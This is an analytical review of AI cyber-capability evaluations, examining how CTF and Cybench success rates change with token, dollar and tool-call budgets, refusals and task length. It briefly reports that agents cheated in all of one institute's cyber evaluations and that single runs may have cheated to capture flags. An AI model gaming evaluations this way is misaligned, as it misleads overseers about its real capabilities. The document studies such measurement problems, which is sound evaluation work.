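The expected number was therefore probably close to three or higher, a gain of about 0.8 points over the last doubling, or 2.5 points per tenfold increase. This is good evidence that the curves as a group had not gone flat. But 0.8 points is only about a seventh of the 5.4 points in AISI's illustration, and the test can't distinguish between gains of these two sizes. The estimate is also less reliable if the same few challenges produced the late solves for several models.

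Agents may have cheated to get some of the solves. In July 2026, AISI reported that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. When two late solves decide whether a model passes, one flag the agent got by cheating could change the result.

McFadyen and colleagues did not test whether the curves were log-linear. That would require comparing the gains over successive doublings, such as 6.25 to 12.5 million tokens, 12.5 to 25 million and 25 to 50 million. The two results they report, an average slope and a pass at the cap, fit a straight line and a curve that rose quickly and then nearly stopped equally well.

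### Reach, reliability and efficiency

A newer model's curve can be higher because the model solves challenges that older models can't, because it succeeds in more of its runs, or because it needs fewer tokens. McFadyen and colleagues measure these separately.

Reach is the share of challenges that a model "unlocks", meaning it solves them in at least two of five runs. Reliability is the share of runs that succeed on those unlocked challenges. Efficiency is the median number of output tokens in the successful runs on those challenges. Each measure has its own regression, with release date scaled so that the oldest model is at 0 and the newest at 1. The coefficient for release date is therefore the estimated change from the oldest model to the newest on a challenge of average difficulty.

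For the CTFs, the coefficient for reach is +0.488, so the newest model is about 49 percentage points more likely than the oldest to unlock an average challenge. The coefficient for reliability is +0.218, or about 22 points. The efficiency regression uses the base-10 logarithm of the token count, so its coefficient of −0.599 means that the newest model needs about a quarter as many output tokens as the oldest (10^−0.599 ≈ 0.25).

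The gains in reach and reliability were larger on harder challenges. The regressions measure difficulty by the median solve rate across models. The estimated gain in reach is 72 points for challenges with a rate 30 points below average, compared with 26 points for those 30 points above. Older models had already unlocked most of the easy challenges, so newer ones had little room to improve on them.

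Efficiency is harder to compare because newer models also solve harder challenges, which may need more tokens. McFadyen and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis on the 27 challenges that all ten models had unlocked. The coefficient shrank to −0.396, which still means the newest model used 40% as many output tokens as the oldest. It is less clear whether the savings were greater on hard or easy challenges. Under the regression formula, the positive interaction of +0.766 means larger savings on harder ones, but in the appendix McFadyen and colleagues interpret a positive value as larger savings on easier ones.

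Reach and reliability overlap. Unlocking a challenge requires at least two successes in five runs, so a model that succeeds in 20% of runs has a 26% chance of unlocking it, while one that succeeds in half its runs has an 81% chance. The second model would seem to have greater reach, although both can solve the challenge and the second is only more reliable. Requiring two successes also inflates the reliability figure. When the model with a true rate of 20% unlocks the challenge, its measured success rate averages 45%.

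Despite the higher averages, AISI reports that newer models did worse than their predecessors on roughly 10% to 30% of tasks, depending on the benchmark.

Greater reach raises the right-hand end of the curve by adding challenges that models could not previously solve at any budget up to the cap. Better reliability raises the curve at the budgets where the additional successes occur. Better efficiency moves the curve left. If total tokens fell by the same factor as output tokens, using a quarter as many would move it left by two doublings. On a line that gains 5.4 points per doubling, this would add about 11 points at every budget without changing the slope.

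A shift of that size should also make successes begin at much smaller budgets, yet the correlation for onset is weak. One possible reason is that onset depends on very few challenges. A model that solves four easy challenges in every run has 20 successes, which takes it past 5%. Even an old model may need few tokens for these, leaving newer models little room to reduce the number. Another possible reason is that the budget counts all tokens, including re-read history, while the efficiency measure counts only output.

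### Other kinds of task

Models improved much less in efficiency on the study's other benchmarks than on the CTFs, and on some they also improved less in reach. The table shows the estimated change from the oldest model to the newest. Asterisks mark results that are not statistically significant.

| Benchmark | Reach | Reliability | Output tokens per solve |
|---|---|---|---|
| CTFs | +49 points | +22 points | 0.25 times |
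| FrontierMath | +63 points | +61 points | 0.68 times* |
| TerminalBench | +25 points | +15 points | 0.67 times |
| Humanity's Last Exam | +19 points | +22 points | 1.07 times* |
| HealthBench | +10 points | +1 point* | 0.51 times |
| SWE-Bench Pro | +4 points | +10 points | 0.81 times |

McFadyen and colleagues conclude that newer models improved mainly in reach and reliability rather than efficiency. That conclusion fits the six benchmarks taken together better than it fits the CTFs, where efficiency also improved a great deal. The comparison is not quite fair, because the CTF models span a year and include Mythos Preview, while the six models on the other benchmarks span only ten months and don't include it.

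The effect of larger budgets also varied. McFadyen and colleagues measured the average gain between the largest budget that published tests typically use and their own cap. Dividing each gain by the number of times the budget doubled makes the gains easier to compare. There is no equivalent figure for the CTFs.

| Benchmark | Budget increase | Gain | Gain per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 1 to 10 million | 11.7 points | 3.5 points |
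| TerminalBench | 7.3 to 10 million | 1.3 points | 2.8 points |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 to 5 million | 11.9 points | 1.9 points |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 16 to 30 million | 0.3 points | 0.3 points |
| HealthBench | 16,000 to 10 million | 0.3 points | 0.03 points |

TerminalBench and SWE-Bench Pro both seem to gain little, but TerminalBench's gain is small mainly because its budget rose by less than 50%. Per doubling of the budget, it gained almost as much as FrontierMath, a set of advanced mathematics problems. The FrontierMath estimate is rough because it comes from only 12 problems and varied widely between models.

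On SWE-Bench Pro, where models modify real software, performance levels off only at the largest token budgets. AISI reports that raising the budget from 1 to 10 million tokens improved performance on the two software benchmarks by about 25%. On HealthBench, models respond to medical conversations without any tools, and another model grades the responses against doctors' criteria. All six models plateaued within 16,000 tokens.

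McFadyen and colleagues suggest that the difference lies in whether a task lets a model use extra tokens productively, by searching further, revising its work, using tools or checking its answer. A CTF agent can do all of these. It can run an exploit, try another if the first fails, and continue until it finds the flag, whereas a model that gives medical advice gets no such signal of success or failure.

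This explanation can still hold for SWE-Bench Pro, where an agent can also run its code, because the agent can write a change that passes its own checks, wrongly treat the task as finished, and then submit much the same answer again. Without feedback, 92% of runs on this benchmark ended because the model repeated itself.

The experiments with feedback support the explanation. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert questions that the models answered without tools, repeated submissions added 25.2 points when the software told the model whether each answer was right, but only 9.3 when it did not. On SWE-Bench Pro, they added 16.0 points with feedback and 12.7 without. On TerminalBench and FrontierMath, where models could check much of their work themselves, feedback made no significant difference.

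HealthBench fits the explanation less well, since feedback did not significantly help there either. McFadyen and colleagues say the models may lack the necessary medical knowledge, the grading may have reached its limit, or the scaffold may be unsuitable. They proposed the explanation after seeing the results and did not test it by making the same task easier or harder to check.

### One long run or several short ones

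The curves show how success rates change when a single run gets more tokens, but an attacker could spend the same tokens on several fresh attempts. McFadyen and colleagues compared one long run with ten short runs that split the same budget, counting the ten as a success if any one of them succeeded. Their comparison did not include cybersecurity.

| Benchmark | Total tokens | One long run | Ten short runs | Total at which ten runs pull ahead |
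|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 10 million | 50.1% | 78.4% | 23,000 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 5 million | 41.7% | 60.6% | 219,000 |
| TerminalBench | 10 million | 65.7% | 72.0% | 5–10 million |
| FrontierMath | 10 million | 62.5% | 65.3% | 9–10 million |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 30 million | 67.3% | 70.1% | 23–30 million |

At the full budget, ten short runs did better on average than one long run, but on the three benchmarks where agents use tools, the long run was better until the total was close to the cap. Below that point, the short runs ended before they could get far enough. Newer models also gained less from splitting the budget. On FrontierMath, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 all did worse with ten short runs than with one long one.

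CTFs probably resemble TerminalBench most, since both require long sequences of commands, but the best way to split a token budget into runs would depend on the challenge. If an agent solves a challenge 40% of the time within 10 million tokens and 60% of the time within 50 million, five runs of 10 million would solve it at least once 92% of the time, much better than one run of 50 million. If the agent never solves a challenge within 10 million tokens but solves it 30% of the time within 50 million, the five short runs would be useless. Around 8% of the tasks in AISI's suite were of this second kind.

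AISI could make this comparison without new runs. It already has five runs per challenge at 50 million tokens, and it could count the first 10 million tokens of each run as a separate short attempt.

Rani, Milner and colleagues (2026) provide some indirect evidence on CTFs in *CTFExplorer*. They placed 40 vulnerable web services in one environment and used a scaffold that assigns a chain of agents to each service. When one agent uses up its budget or stalls, the next takes over with a summary of what the earlier agents tried. They tested three settings, from many agents with small budgets to a few with large ones. The numbers of solved services in the table are calculated from the averages they report.

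| Budget per agent | Most agents per service | GPT-5.2, turns per agent | GPT-5.2, solved | Opus 4.5, turns per agent | Opus 4.5, solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0.15 | 10 | 34.5 | 25 of 40 | 7.3 | 10 of 40 |
| $0.30 | 7 | 38.5 | 22 of 40 | 10.9 | 10 of 40 |
| $1.00 | 4 | 49.1 | 24 of 40 | 19.0 | 15 of 40 |

In every setting, successful attempts had more turns per agent than failed ones. Successful attempts used between one and two agents on average, while attempts that reached a dead end used about four to nine. Rani and colleagues conclude that success depends on continuous reasoning within one agent, and that handing over to new agents breaks up that reasoning.

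The scaffold could produce much of this pattern. An agent that judges it is making good progress can ask up to four times for more budget, so productive agents get more turns. The scaffold also uses more agents on hard services because the first ones fail. The comparison between settings avoids these problems, but it shows no benefit for GPT-5.2. Opus 4.5 solved five more services with the longest-running agents, but that setting also allowed up to $4.00 per service before extensions, compared with $1.50 in the first setting.

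The solved counts are uncertain too. In the main results, GPT-5.2 captured 7 correct flags from the 40 services, compared with 22 to 25 solved services in this experiment. Handovers also sometimes succeed. In one case that Rani and colleagues describe, five agents gradually worked out how a website filtered commands, and the sixth captured the flag in four turns.

### Beyond 50 million tokens

The longest runs in the study, at up to 100 million tokens, were on The Last Ones, AISI's simulated attack on a corporate network. The agent has to steal data from a protected database, which involves scanning the network, stealing passwords and moving between machines. McFadyen and colleagues found that three of the five models they compared were still making progress at the 100-million-token limit. These curves include partial credit, so they can't be compared directly with the CTF curves. No model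 in AISI's tests completed the whole attack with less than 30 million tokens, so under CTF-style scoring every model would have scored zero up to that point. The Last Ones is also a single task, so one difficult step can stall every run.

There is very little evidence on CTF performance beyond 50 million tokens. AISI gives no scores, curves or model names to support its statement that the latest models did even better above 100 million. Its evaluation of Mythos Preview in April 2026 used up to 50 million tokens for the harder CTF challenges and 100 million only for simulated network attacks.

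The same limits apply in AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026. With 2.5 million tokens per run, the open model GLM-5.2 performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6. When AISI raised the budget to 50 million and used a larger set of tasks, each open model still matched the same closed models. This suggests that models with similar scores at a small budget also gain similar amounts from a larger one, although the task set changed at the same time as the budget.

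According to *CT0*, OpenAI's and Anthropic's system cards omit the token and turn budgets for each task, so readers can't tell where the companies' CTF scores belong on the budget axis of these curves.

AISI's challenges may also be too easy to show what the newest models could do with 100 million tokens. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 already solved nearly all of the longest ones under a cap of 2.5 million. According to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026), GPT-5.5 failed any runs on only one of them, and it solved that one in every run once the cap was removed.

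Harder tests leave more room for improvement. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes FrontierCyber, a set of 226 challenges in which models attack current commercial software and hardware with no deliberately planted weaknesses. GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of them and the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34, but neither solved any in the hardest category. These are not CTF challenges, but a CTF test of similar difficulty, run at 100 million tokens or more, could show whether the curves continue to rise.

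## Cybench under dollar, token and tool-call caps

The best model in the original 2024 Cybench test solved 17.5% of the challenges. By mid-2026, the best models solved nearly all of them. In *Beyond Success Rate*, published in July 2026, Kassianik and colleagues measured how much of that success depends on spending. They gave each agent a shell and Python and ran it three times on each of 39 Cybench challenges, for 117 runs per model. The scaffold compacted the history when it filled 90% of the context window. Most runs had a cap of $2.10, and the researchers then applied a lower cap of $0.80 to the finished runs.

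### Gains above $0.80

Going from $0.80 to $2.10 is 1.39 doublings. The last two columns follow from the published success rates.

| Model | Success at $0.80 | Success at $2.10 | Gain in points (95% interval) | Gain per doubling | Failed runs rescued |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 91.5% | 94.0% | 2.6 (0.0 to 6.0) | 1.8 | 3 of 10 |
| DeepSeek v4 Flash | 76.1% | 86.3% | 10.3 (4.3 to 17.1) | 7.4 | 12 of 28 |
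| Claude Opus 4.8 | 55.6% | 74.4% | 18.8 (10.3 to 29.1) | 13.5 | 22 of 52 |

Kassianik and colleagues calculated the intervals by resampling whole challenges, keeping each challenge's three runs together because runs on the same challenge tend to succeed or fail together. Treating all 117 runs as independent would have given Opus 4.8 an interval of about 12 to 26 points, which is too narrow. GPT-5.5's interval starts at zero because the model had only three late solves, and some resamples contain none of them.

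Opus 4.8 gained seven times as many points as GPT-5.5, mostly because it had more room to improve. GPT-5.5 had failed only 10 runs at $0.80. With the extra money, 30% of those runs succeeded, compared with 43% of DeepSeek v4 Flash's failed runs and 42% of Opus 4.8's. GPT-5.5's lower rate could easily be due to chance, since it is based on only ten runs. Its remaining failures were probably also on harder challenges.

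The measured gap between models also depends on the cap. Opus 4.8 was 36 points behind GPT-5.5 at $0.80 but only 20 points behind at $2.10. Two budgets are too few to show whether a curve is log-linear. The full curves, plotted against both dollars and tokens, were still rising near the limit, most clearly for Opus 4.8 and DeepSeek v4 Flash.

The table omits DeepSeek v4 Pro because its runs stopped at $0.75, so they don't show whether a larger budget would help. It scored 43.9%, which is 42 points below the Flash version with a $2.10 budget but only 32 points below Flash with $0.80, so the low cap exaggerates its deficit.

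### What a dollar cap pays for

A dollar cap gives cheaper models more tokens, and caching makes re-read history count for less. At Inspect's example prices ($2.00 per million fresh input tokens and $0.10 per million cached ones) and 1,000 new tokens per turn, ignoring the higher price of output, n turns cost about

$0.002n + $0.00005n².

The first term is the cost of new tokens and the second is the cost of re-reading old ones. New tokens make up most of the cost until turn 40, and re-reading does after that. A budget of $0.80 pays for about 108 turns and $2.10 pays for about 186, so 2.6 times the money pays for only 1.7 times as many turns, while total tokens roughly triple. The slope of a curve plotted against dollars falls between the slopes of the same curve plotted against turns and against tokens.

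With a model ten times as expensive, $2.10 would pay for only about 48 turns.

### Many cheap calls or a few good ones

Kassianik and colleagues also capped the number of tool calls retrospectively. Most models' curves flattened within about 50 calls, but DeepSeek v4 Flash was still solving more challenges after 800. GPT-5.5 averaged 20.6 calls per run and DeepSeek v4 Flash averaged 144.7. A run of 800 calls costs less than $2.10 only if calls average about a quarter of a cent or less.

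In a simple model, many weak calls can replace a few good ones. Suppose a challenge depends on one discovery and each call has an independent chance q of producing it. The chance of success within n calls is then 1 − (1 − q)^n. If q is 10%, an agent succeeds 88% of the time within 20 calls. An agent with a seventh of that q needs about 147 calls to match this rate, and it costs about the same to run if its calls are a seventh of the price. With the number of calls on a logarithmic axis, the weaker agent's success curve has almost the same shape but lies about 2.8 doublings to the right.

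By this reasoning, if one model's success rate flattened at 50 calls, that of an agent whose calls were a seventh as good would flatten at about 350. DeepSeek v4 Flash kept solving challenges well past 350 calls, so some of its late solves probably took far more than seven times as many calls as the other model needed.

This substitution works only if each new call has some chance of making the discovery. Repeating a failed command uses up the budget without improving the chance of success. In tests by Seah and colleagues, failed runs with the standard prompt averaged 133 messages and successful ones 28, yet larger token budgets barely helped. The target must also allow hundreds of attempts, as a CTF server usually does.

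For expensive models, the dollar cap may explain why the curves flatten at around 50 calls. If $2.10 pays for only 48 turns, almost no run can reach turn 60, so the tool-call curve must be flat from there. That may have happened to Opus 4.8, whose success was still rising steeply with spending. The cap is less likely to explain the flattening for GPT-5.5, which solved most challenges for under $0.80.

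### When few challenges remain

GPT-5.5 failed only 7 of its 117 runs, so an unlimited budget could have added no more than 6 percentage points. Anthropic ran Claude Mythos Preview ten times on each of 35 Cybench challenges, and all 350 runs succeeded. In the model's system card, Anthropic says the benchmark is no longer informative enough about frontier models. Applying smaller caps to the 350 runs could still show how few tokens the model needed. In the same card, Anthropic reports that performance on outside testers' harder cyber evaluations kept rising up to the token limit.

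Two months earlier, Anthropic had reported that Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in 93% of single runs on 37 challenges and solved every challenge at least once in 30 attempts. Its failures therefore came from inconsistency on challenges it could solve.

The two models that Seah and colleagues tested also had flat curves on Cybench, but at much lower success rates. They averaged 10.5% and 8.2% with the standard prompt, and their gains had mostly ended before 1 million tokens. About 90% of runs still failed, so the models or the scaffold must have caused the plateau, not a shortage of unsolved challenges.

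Testing errors can also create a false ceiling on success rates. Anthropic found that its grading software had marked some correct Cybench submissions as wrong, which could make a solved challenge look unsolved at any budget. Kassianik and colleagues counted six MiniMax M3 runs as failures because of provider errors such as timeouts, which limited the model's highest possible score to 94.9%. Its actual score was well below that, at 76.5%.

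### Refusals

A curve can also stay flat near zero because the model or its provider refuses the task. Claude Fable 5 scored zero in the tests by Kassianik and colleagues because a content filter blocked all 117 runs. In its first test, GPT-5.6 Sol solved 11 runs (9.4%) and the other 106 ended in refusals. GPT-5.6 Terra, a sibling model, solved 77 runs, had 39 refusals, and failed one run without a refusal.

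If a share r of runs ends in refusal, the measured curve is

S(t) = (1 − r) · A(t),

where A(t) is the success rate of the remaining runs at budget t. With r at 90.6%, a gain of 7 points per doubling shrinks to 0.7. On the plot, the curve looks like that of a weak model. The logs can show the difference, especially if the refused runs ended after very few tokens.

A filter that checks every turn could also flatten a success-rate curve at large budgets. If each turn had a 1% chance of triggering a block, 82% of runs would get through 20 turns but only 23% would get through 145. An agent that relies on many cheap calls would be blocked much more often than one that needs only a few.

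Later in July, after OpenAI had granted the researchers' account a form of trusted access, Sol's score rose to 87.2% and Terra's to 85.5%. Refusals probably explain most of Sol's earlier score, but Kassianik and colleagues caution that the date and the provider's systems had also changed. The score of a third model, GPT-5.6 Luna, fell from 79.5% to 72.6%. On the log-investigation tasks, where refusals were rare, all three models' scores fell by 12 to 15 points.

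Terra's results also suggest that the refusals were not spread randomly across challenges. Of the 78 runs without a refusal in the first test, only one failed. In the later test, 17 of the 117 total runs failed. The refusals may have occurred mostly on challenges that were hard for Terra anyway. If so, excluding refused runs would overestimate what the model could do with full access.

Refusals can come from the model or from software around it. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the cyber defense window narrows* describes production safeguards that screen cybersecurity requests and sometimes block legitimate defensive work. OpenAI can remove these safeguards for trusted users, but GPT-5.6 Sol still refuses some requests, such as testing attacks on live production systems. Anthropic's April 2026 card for Mythos Preview describes a plan to block many or most requests for exploit development in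 general-release models with strong hacking skills. Many CTF challenges require exploit development, so an evaluator without special access may be unable to measure how such a model's success rate changes with its budget.

### The same agents on security logs

On BOTS v1, the questions about security logs, doubling DeepSeek v4 Flash's cap from $2.10 to $4.20 added only 0.9 points. But the agent spent about $0.47 per run on average under the lower cap and $0.42 under the higher one, which means few runs could have needed more than $2.10.

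Opus 4.8 had the highest score on BOTS v1, 93.9%, with only six or seven tool calls per run, while DeepSeek v4 Flash made about 48 and scored 73.0%. Raising Opus 4.8's budget above $0.80 added 2.6 points on BOTS v1, compared with 18.8 on Cybench. The researchers' explanation is that a CTF agent can use extra money to explore further and recover from false starts, whereas an agent investigating logs often spends it on more searches after overlooking the field that mattered.

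This contrast does not hold for every model. GPT-5.5 gained 6.9 points above $0.80 on BOTS v1 but only 2.6 on Cybench, where it had little left to gain. Some BOTS answers may also come from training data. Given only the questions and no tools, GPT-5.5 scored 54.9% and Opus 4.8 scored 50.0%. A larger search budget cannot improve results on questions a model already answers correctly without searching.

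### Cybench results under time and step limits

In *Towards Cybersecurity SuperIntelligence (CSI)*, Mayoral-Vilches, Balassone and colleagues (2026) ran one model, alias2-mini, in five scaffolds on 33 Cybench challenges. They capped each run's clock time at Cybench's estimate for the challenge. The averages below are calculated from their totals.

| Scaffold | Solved | Commands per run | Input tokens per run | Cost per run |
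|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 15 of 33 | 254 | 30.6 million | $155 |
| Codex | 15 of 33 | 104 | 10.3 million | $52 |
| GCAI | 10 of 33 | 295 | 8.9 million | $39 |
| Mistral Vibe | 10 of 33 | 94 | 5.8 million | $29 |
| CAI | 7 of 33 | 12 | 4.8 million | $22 |

With the same model, Codex solved as many challenges as Claude Code while using a third of the tokens and money. GCAI issued the most commands but solved five fewer challenges than either. Issuing more commands therefore doesn't help by itself, although each scaffold ran only once per challenge, so chance could account for some of the differences. The costs are also uncertain, since the CAI scaffold supposedly stops at $10 per run but averaged $22.

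More time would not necessarily have helped the slower scaffolds. GCAI solved a challenge called Crushing in 1.5 minutes and 37 calls, while Claude Code and Codex used the full 30 minutes without finding the flag. GCAI's quick solves should be interpreted with some caution, because its developers had repeatedly revised it based on its results on Cybench challenges.

Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues also ran four scaffolds in parallel and let them share findings. They solved 19 challenges for $5,480, while Claude Code alone solved 15 for a similar $5,122. Without sharing, four parallel scaffolds solved 17 for $7,322. Sharing findings may therefore make parallel runs a better use of a budget, but the advantage is only two challenges.

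Other evaluations use much tighter or looser limits. *CT0* allows five steps per question, and within that limit specialised training raised the score of an open model with about 4 billion parameters from 7.6% to 21.1%. *Feyospace-v1* (2026) sets no turn limit and gives each agent four hours, compacting the context when it reaches 90% of a 262,144-token window. Up to 32 tasks share a machine, so the number of tokens an agent can use in four hours may depend on how busy the machine is. *Feyospace-v1* compares its own models, tested this way, with scores published by the developers of closed models, possibly from runs with very different budgets.

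Such comparisons can make a newer model look worse than an older one. Anthropic reported 93% for Opus 4.6 without stating a token or turn budget, while the newer Opus 4.8 scored 74.4% with a cap of $2.10 per run. The tight cap plausibly lowered the newer model's score, which was still rising by about 13.5 points each time the budget doubled. At that rate, Opus 4.8 would reach 93% at about $5.50 per run, though its gains would probably slow as fewer challenges remained. Differences in scaffolds, safeguards and the choice of challenges may also explain part of the gap.

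## Task length, required tokens and the shape of the curve

How much an agent gains from a larger budget depends on how many tokens it needs to solve the remaining challenges. In July 2026, AISI reported that tasks that take a skilled human longer also require more tokens. For each of 78 CTF challenges, it took the successful run that used the fewest tokens, from any of 11 models released between April 2025 and April 2026. It did the same for 211 of METR's software tasks, using 20 models released between March 2023 and December 2025.

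In both sets, the relationship is a power law,

T = c · h^α,

where T is the fewest tokens any agent needed, h is the human completion time, c is a constant and α is an exponent of roughly 0.7 to 1.0. With an exponent of 1, a task that takes a human ten times as long needs ten times the tokens. With 0.7, it needs five times.

The number of turns needed rises more slowly than the number of tokens. If tokens grow with the square of the number of turns, turns grow with h^(α/2), so a task 100 times as long would need 25 to 100 times the tokens but only 5 to 10 times the turns.

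### The exponent and the rule of thumb

AISI also gives a rule of thumb that an agent needs thousands of tokens for a one-minute task, millions for an hour-long task and billions for a week of work. This is a much steeper rise than the exponent implies. The table starts from 5,000 tokens for one minute and counts a week as 40 working hours.

| Human time | Tokens if α = 0.7 | Tokens if α = 1.0 | Rule of thumb |
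|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 5,000 | 5,000 | thousands |
| 1 hour | 88,000 | 300,000 | millions |
| 1 week | 1.2 million | 12 million | billions |

An hour is 60 times as long as a minute, so a thousandfold rise in tokens between them implies an exponent of log(1,000)/log(60), or about 1.7. From an hour to a week, the exponent is about 1.9. The rule is meant to be rough, but the gap remains even on a generous reading. Going from 10,000 tokens for a one-minute task to 1 million for a one-hour task still implies an exponent of 1.1, and reaching 1 billion for a one-week task implies 1.5 over the whole range from a minute to a week.

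AISI's other results fit the exponent better than the rule. Its suite has six CTF challenges that take a human eight hours or more. With a cap of 2.5 million tokens, Claude Mythos Preview solved all six in every run, so the successful run with the fewest tokens on each challenge used no more than that. A line from 5,000 tokens at one minute to 2.5 million at ten hours has an exponent of 0.97.

The Last Ones, AISI's 20-hour network attack, needed 30 million tokens. That is well above the CTF line but far below the rule of thumb, which gives about 270 million even at its lowest reading (1 million tokens for an hour-long task and 1 billion for a week-long one). AISI also mentions a model that used up to 1 billion tokens to rebuild a program in Epoch AI's MirrorCode test, but that job would have taken an engineer weeks.

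AISI described the paper behind the power law as forthcoming, but no full version appears to have been published. Without it, nobody outside AISI can check whether the rule and the exponent describe the same quantity. The rule may refer to typical or reliable runs instead of the ones that use the fewest tokens.

### What the cheapest successes leave out

This analysis includes only tasks that some agent solved. Tasks that need more tokens than the cap are missing, and most of them are probably long, so the long tasks that remain need unusually few tokens for their length. This lowers the estimated exponent. In the invented example below, the true exponent is 1 and the cap is 50 million tokens.

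| Human time | Cheap task | Typical task | Expensive task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 0.1 million | 1 million | 10 million |
| 10 hours | 1 million | 10 million | 100 million (unsolved) |
| 100 hours | 10 million | 100 million (unsolved) | 1 billion (unsolved) |

A power law, fitted as a line on log-log axes, has an exponent of 1 for all nine tasks and 0.5 for the six solved ones.

For AISI's CTFs, this bias is probably small among the longest challenges, because Mythos Preview solved all of them. The software tasks are more exposed to it, since the newest model tested on them dates from December 2025. Random errors in the human times also flatten a fitted line, and AISI timed experts on only a little over a third of its challenges, so the other times are estimates.

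Using only the successful run with the fewest tokens shifts the exponent the other way. If each of the 11 models made five runs, an easy challenge could have 55 successes and a hard one only two. Suppose the token counts of successful runs typically vary by a factor of two. The lowest of 55 counts would then be about a fifth of the typical number, and the lowest of two about two-thirds. Short tasks would therefore appear to need fewer tokens, relative to long ones, than they really do. The minimum is also unreliable because a single run that guessed the flag or cheated can set it.

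### How well human time predicts a single run

The time a human needs for a task is a weak guide to how many tokens an agent will use on that particular task. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (2026) compared total tokens with experts' time estimates on the 500 software repairs in SWE-bench Verified and found a Kendall correlation of only 0.32. Of the tasks rated at under 15 minutes, 6.7% used more tokens than the average task rated at over an hour, while 11.1% of the tasks rated at over an hour used fewer than the average task rated at under 15 minutes.

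These results are compatible with AISI's because SWE-bench Verified covers a narrow range of human times, while AISI's challenges vary from very short to 12 hours long. With an exponent of 0.7 to 1.0, a fourfold difference in human time changes the expected tokens by a factor of 2.6 to 4. Ordinary variation between tasks can easily hide a change of that size, but it would hide the effect of a 500-fold difference in human time much less easily.

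*TokenCast* (2026) found that GPT-5.4's token use varied substantially even between runs of the same task, using tasks from four benchmarks. The paper also presents a method for forecasting how many tokens a run will use. At the start of a task, the method's ranges were meant to contain the actual number of tokens 90% of the time and did so 82% of the time. The agent's own model predicted ranges that contained it only 53% of the time. Human time can therefore help an evaluator choose a budget for a group of long challenges, but a cap set close to the predicted number of tokens would cut off many runs.

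### Why a mixed set of tasks gives a nearly straight curve

The wide range of token requirements can explain why success often rises by similar amounts with each doubling of the budget. Suppose that every token an agent spends on a task has the same small chance of leading to the solution. The probability of success within a budget B is then

1 − exp(−B/m),

where m is the average number of tokens needed. No single curve of this kind is straight on a logarithmic axis. It stays near zero, rises over about a twentyfold range and flattens near 100%. But the average of several can look straight, as in this example with three tasks.

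| Budget (tokens) | m = 0.1 million | m = 1 million | m = 10 million | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 million | 63% | 10% | 1% | 25% |
| 1 million | 100% | 63% | 10% | 58% |
| 10 million | 100% | 100% | 63% | 88% |
| 100 million | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The first two tenfold increases add 33 and 30 percentage points, so the growth is almost log-linear. The last adds only 12 because no harder tasks remain.

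In the middle of the range, the slope is the share of tasks whose token requirements fall within each tenfold interval. Here that is one task in three, or 33 points. Adding one task with an m of 0.01 million and another with an m of 100 million would reduce the share to one in five and the slope to 20 points, even though the agent would be just as capable. The slope therefore depends on the choice of tasks as well as the model, which is a reason not to compare slopes between different CTF suites.

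AISI suggests that its power law helps explain the smooth curves, since each increase in budget lets agents solve another group of longer tasks. Human solve times for Cybench's challenges span a factor of about 750, so with an exponent of 0.7 to 1.0, the required tokens would span a factor of 100 to 750. If the challenges were evenly spread over that range on a log scale, the curve could stay nearly straight for two to three tenfold increases in budget before it flattened.

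Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues had already found a similar effect in language models that try each problem many times. They confirmed that the failure rate on any single problem falls exponentially with the number of attempts. Across a whole set of problems, the average success rate improves much more slowly, and its negative logarithm follows a power law in the number of attempts. The easy problems are solved early, so the hard ones that remain determine the rest of the curve.

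A long run differs somewhat from many short attempts. In *Decomposing Smooth Agentic Inference Scaling*, Jorgensen, Mitchell and colleagues found that the number of tokens needed for a given task varies less, on a logarithmic scale, than the constant-chance formula would predict. This makes sense if an agent has to complete several steps in order, because it can't succeed before it has had time to finish them all. They therefore approximate each task's curve with a sigmoid (an S shape) based on a model of progress as a random walk.

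When each task's success rate rises more steeply with the token budget, a small benchmark's overall curve becomes less even. Suppose the three tasks above each go from 10% to 90% success over a fourfold range of tokens instead of a twentyfold one. Roughly tripling the budget from 0.18 to 0.56 million tokens then adds 10 points to the overall success rate, and tripling it again adds 24. A set of 71 challenges can produce a smoother curve if their token requirements are spread fairly evenly.

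*EdgeBench* (2026), which tests how agents learn from their environment over time, also found jagged curves for single tasks but a smooth average. The average fits a sigmoid with a ceiling when time is plotted on a logarithmic axis. Such a sigmoid is easy to mistake for a straight line because, between 25% and 75% of the ceiling, it stays at least three-quarters as steep as at its midpoint. By 90%, it is only about a third as steep.

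### Time horizons at different budgets

A time horizon converts success rates into the length of task a model can handle, so it also depends on the budget. AISI estimates it by fitting a logistic curve to success rates at different task lengths. In its simplest form, the curve is

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a − b · log2(h)))),

where P is the probability of success on a task that takes a human time h. A larger budget raises a, and b measures how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon is the value of h at which P is 0.8.

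When b is small, modest gains in success rate lengthen the horizon considerably. With b at 0.5, a model that solves 70% of four-hour tasks has an 80% horizon of 1.9 hours. If a larger budget lets it solve 80% of them, the horizon rises to four hours.

AISI and the AI safety research firm Lyptus Research both measured large shifts on cyber tasks. Lyptus tested 291 tasks with the help of ten security professionals, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. The last column is calculated from the other figures.

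| Test | Horizon | Budget increase | Horizon increase | Increase per doubling of tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, one recent model | 80% | 2.5 to 50 million | 40 minutes to 4 hours | 1.5 times |
| AISI, frontier trend | 80% | 2.5 to 50 million | 2 to 14 hours | 1.6 times |
| Lyptus, GPT-5.3 Codex | 50% | 2 to 10 million | 3.1 to 10.5 hours | 1.7 times |

The agreement is encouraging, though the two groups used different tasks and success thresholds.

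Raising the token budget 20-fold lengthened AISI's horizons six- or sevenfold. If tokens were the only limit and the power law held, they would have lengthened at least 20-fold, so the models' ability must also have limited the horizons. The tokens needed for 80% success therefore rose with task length to the power of 1.5 to 1.7, much faster than the smallest number of tokens used in a successful run.

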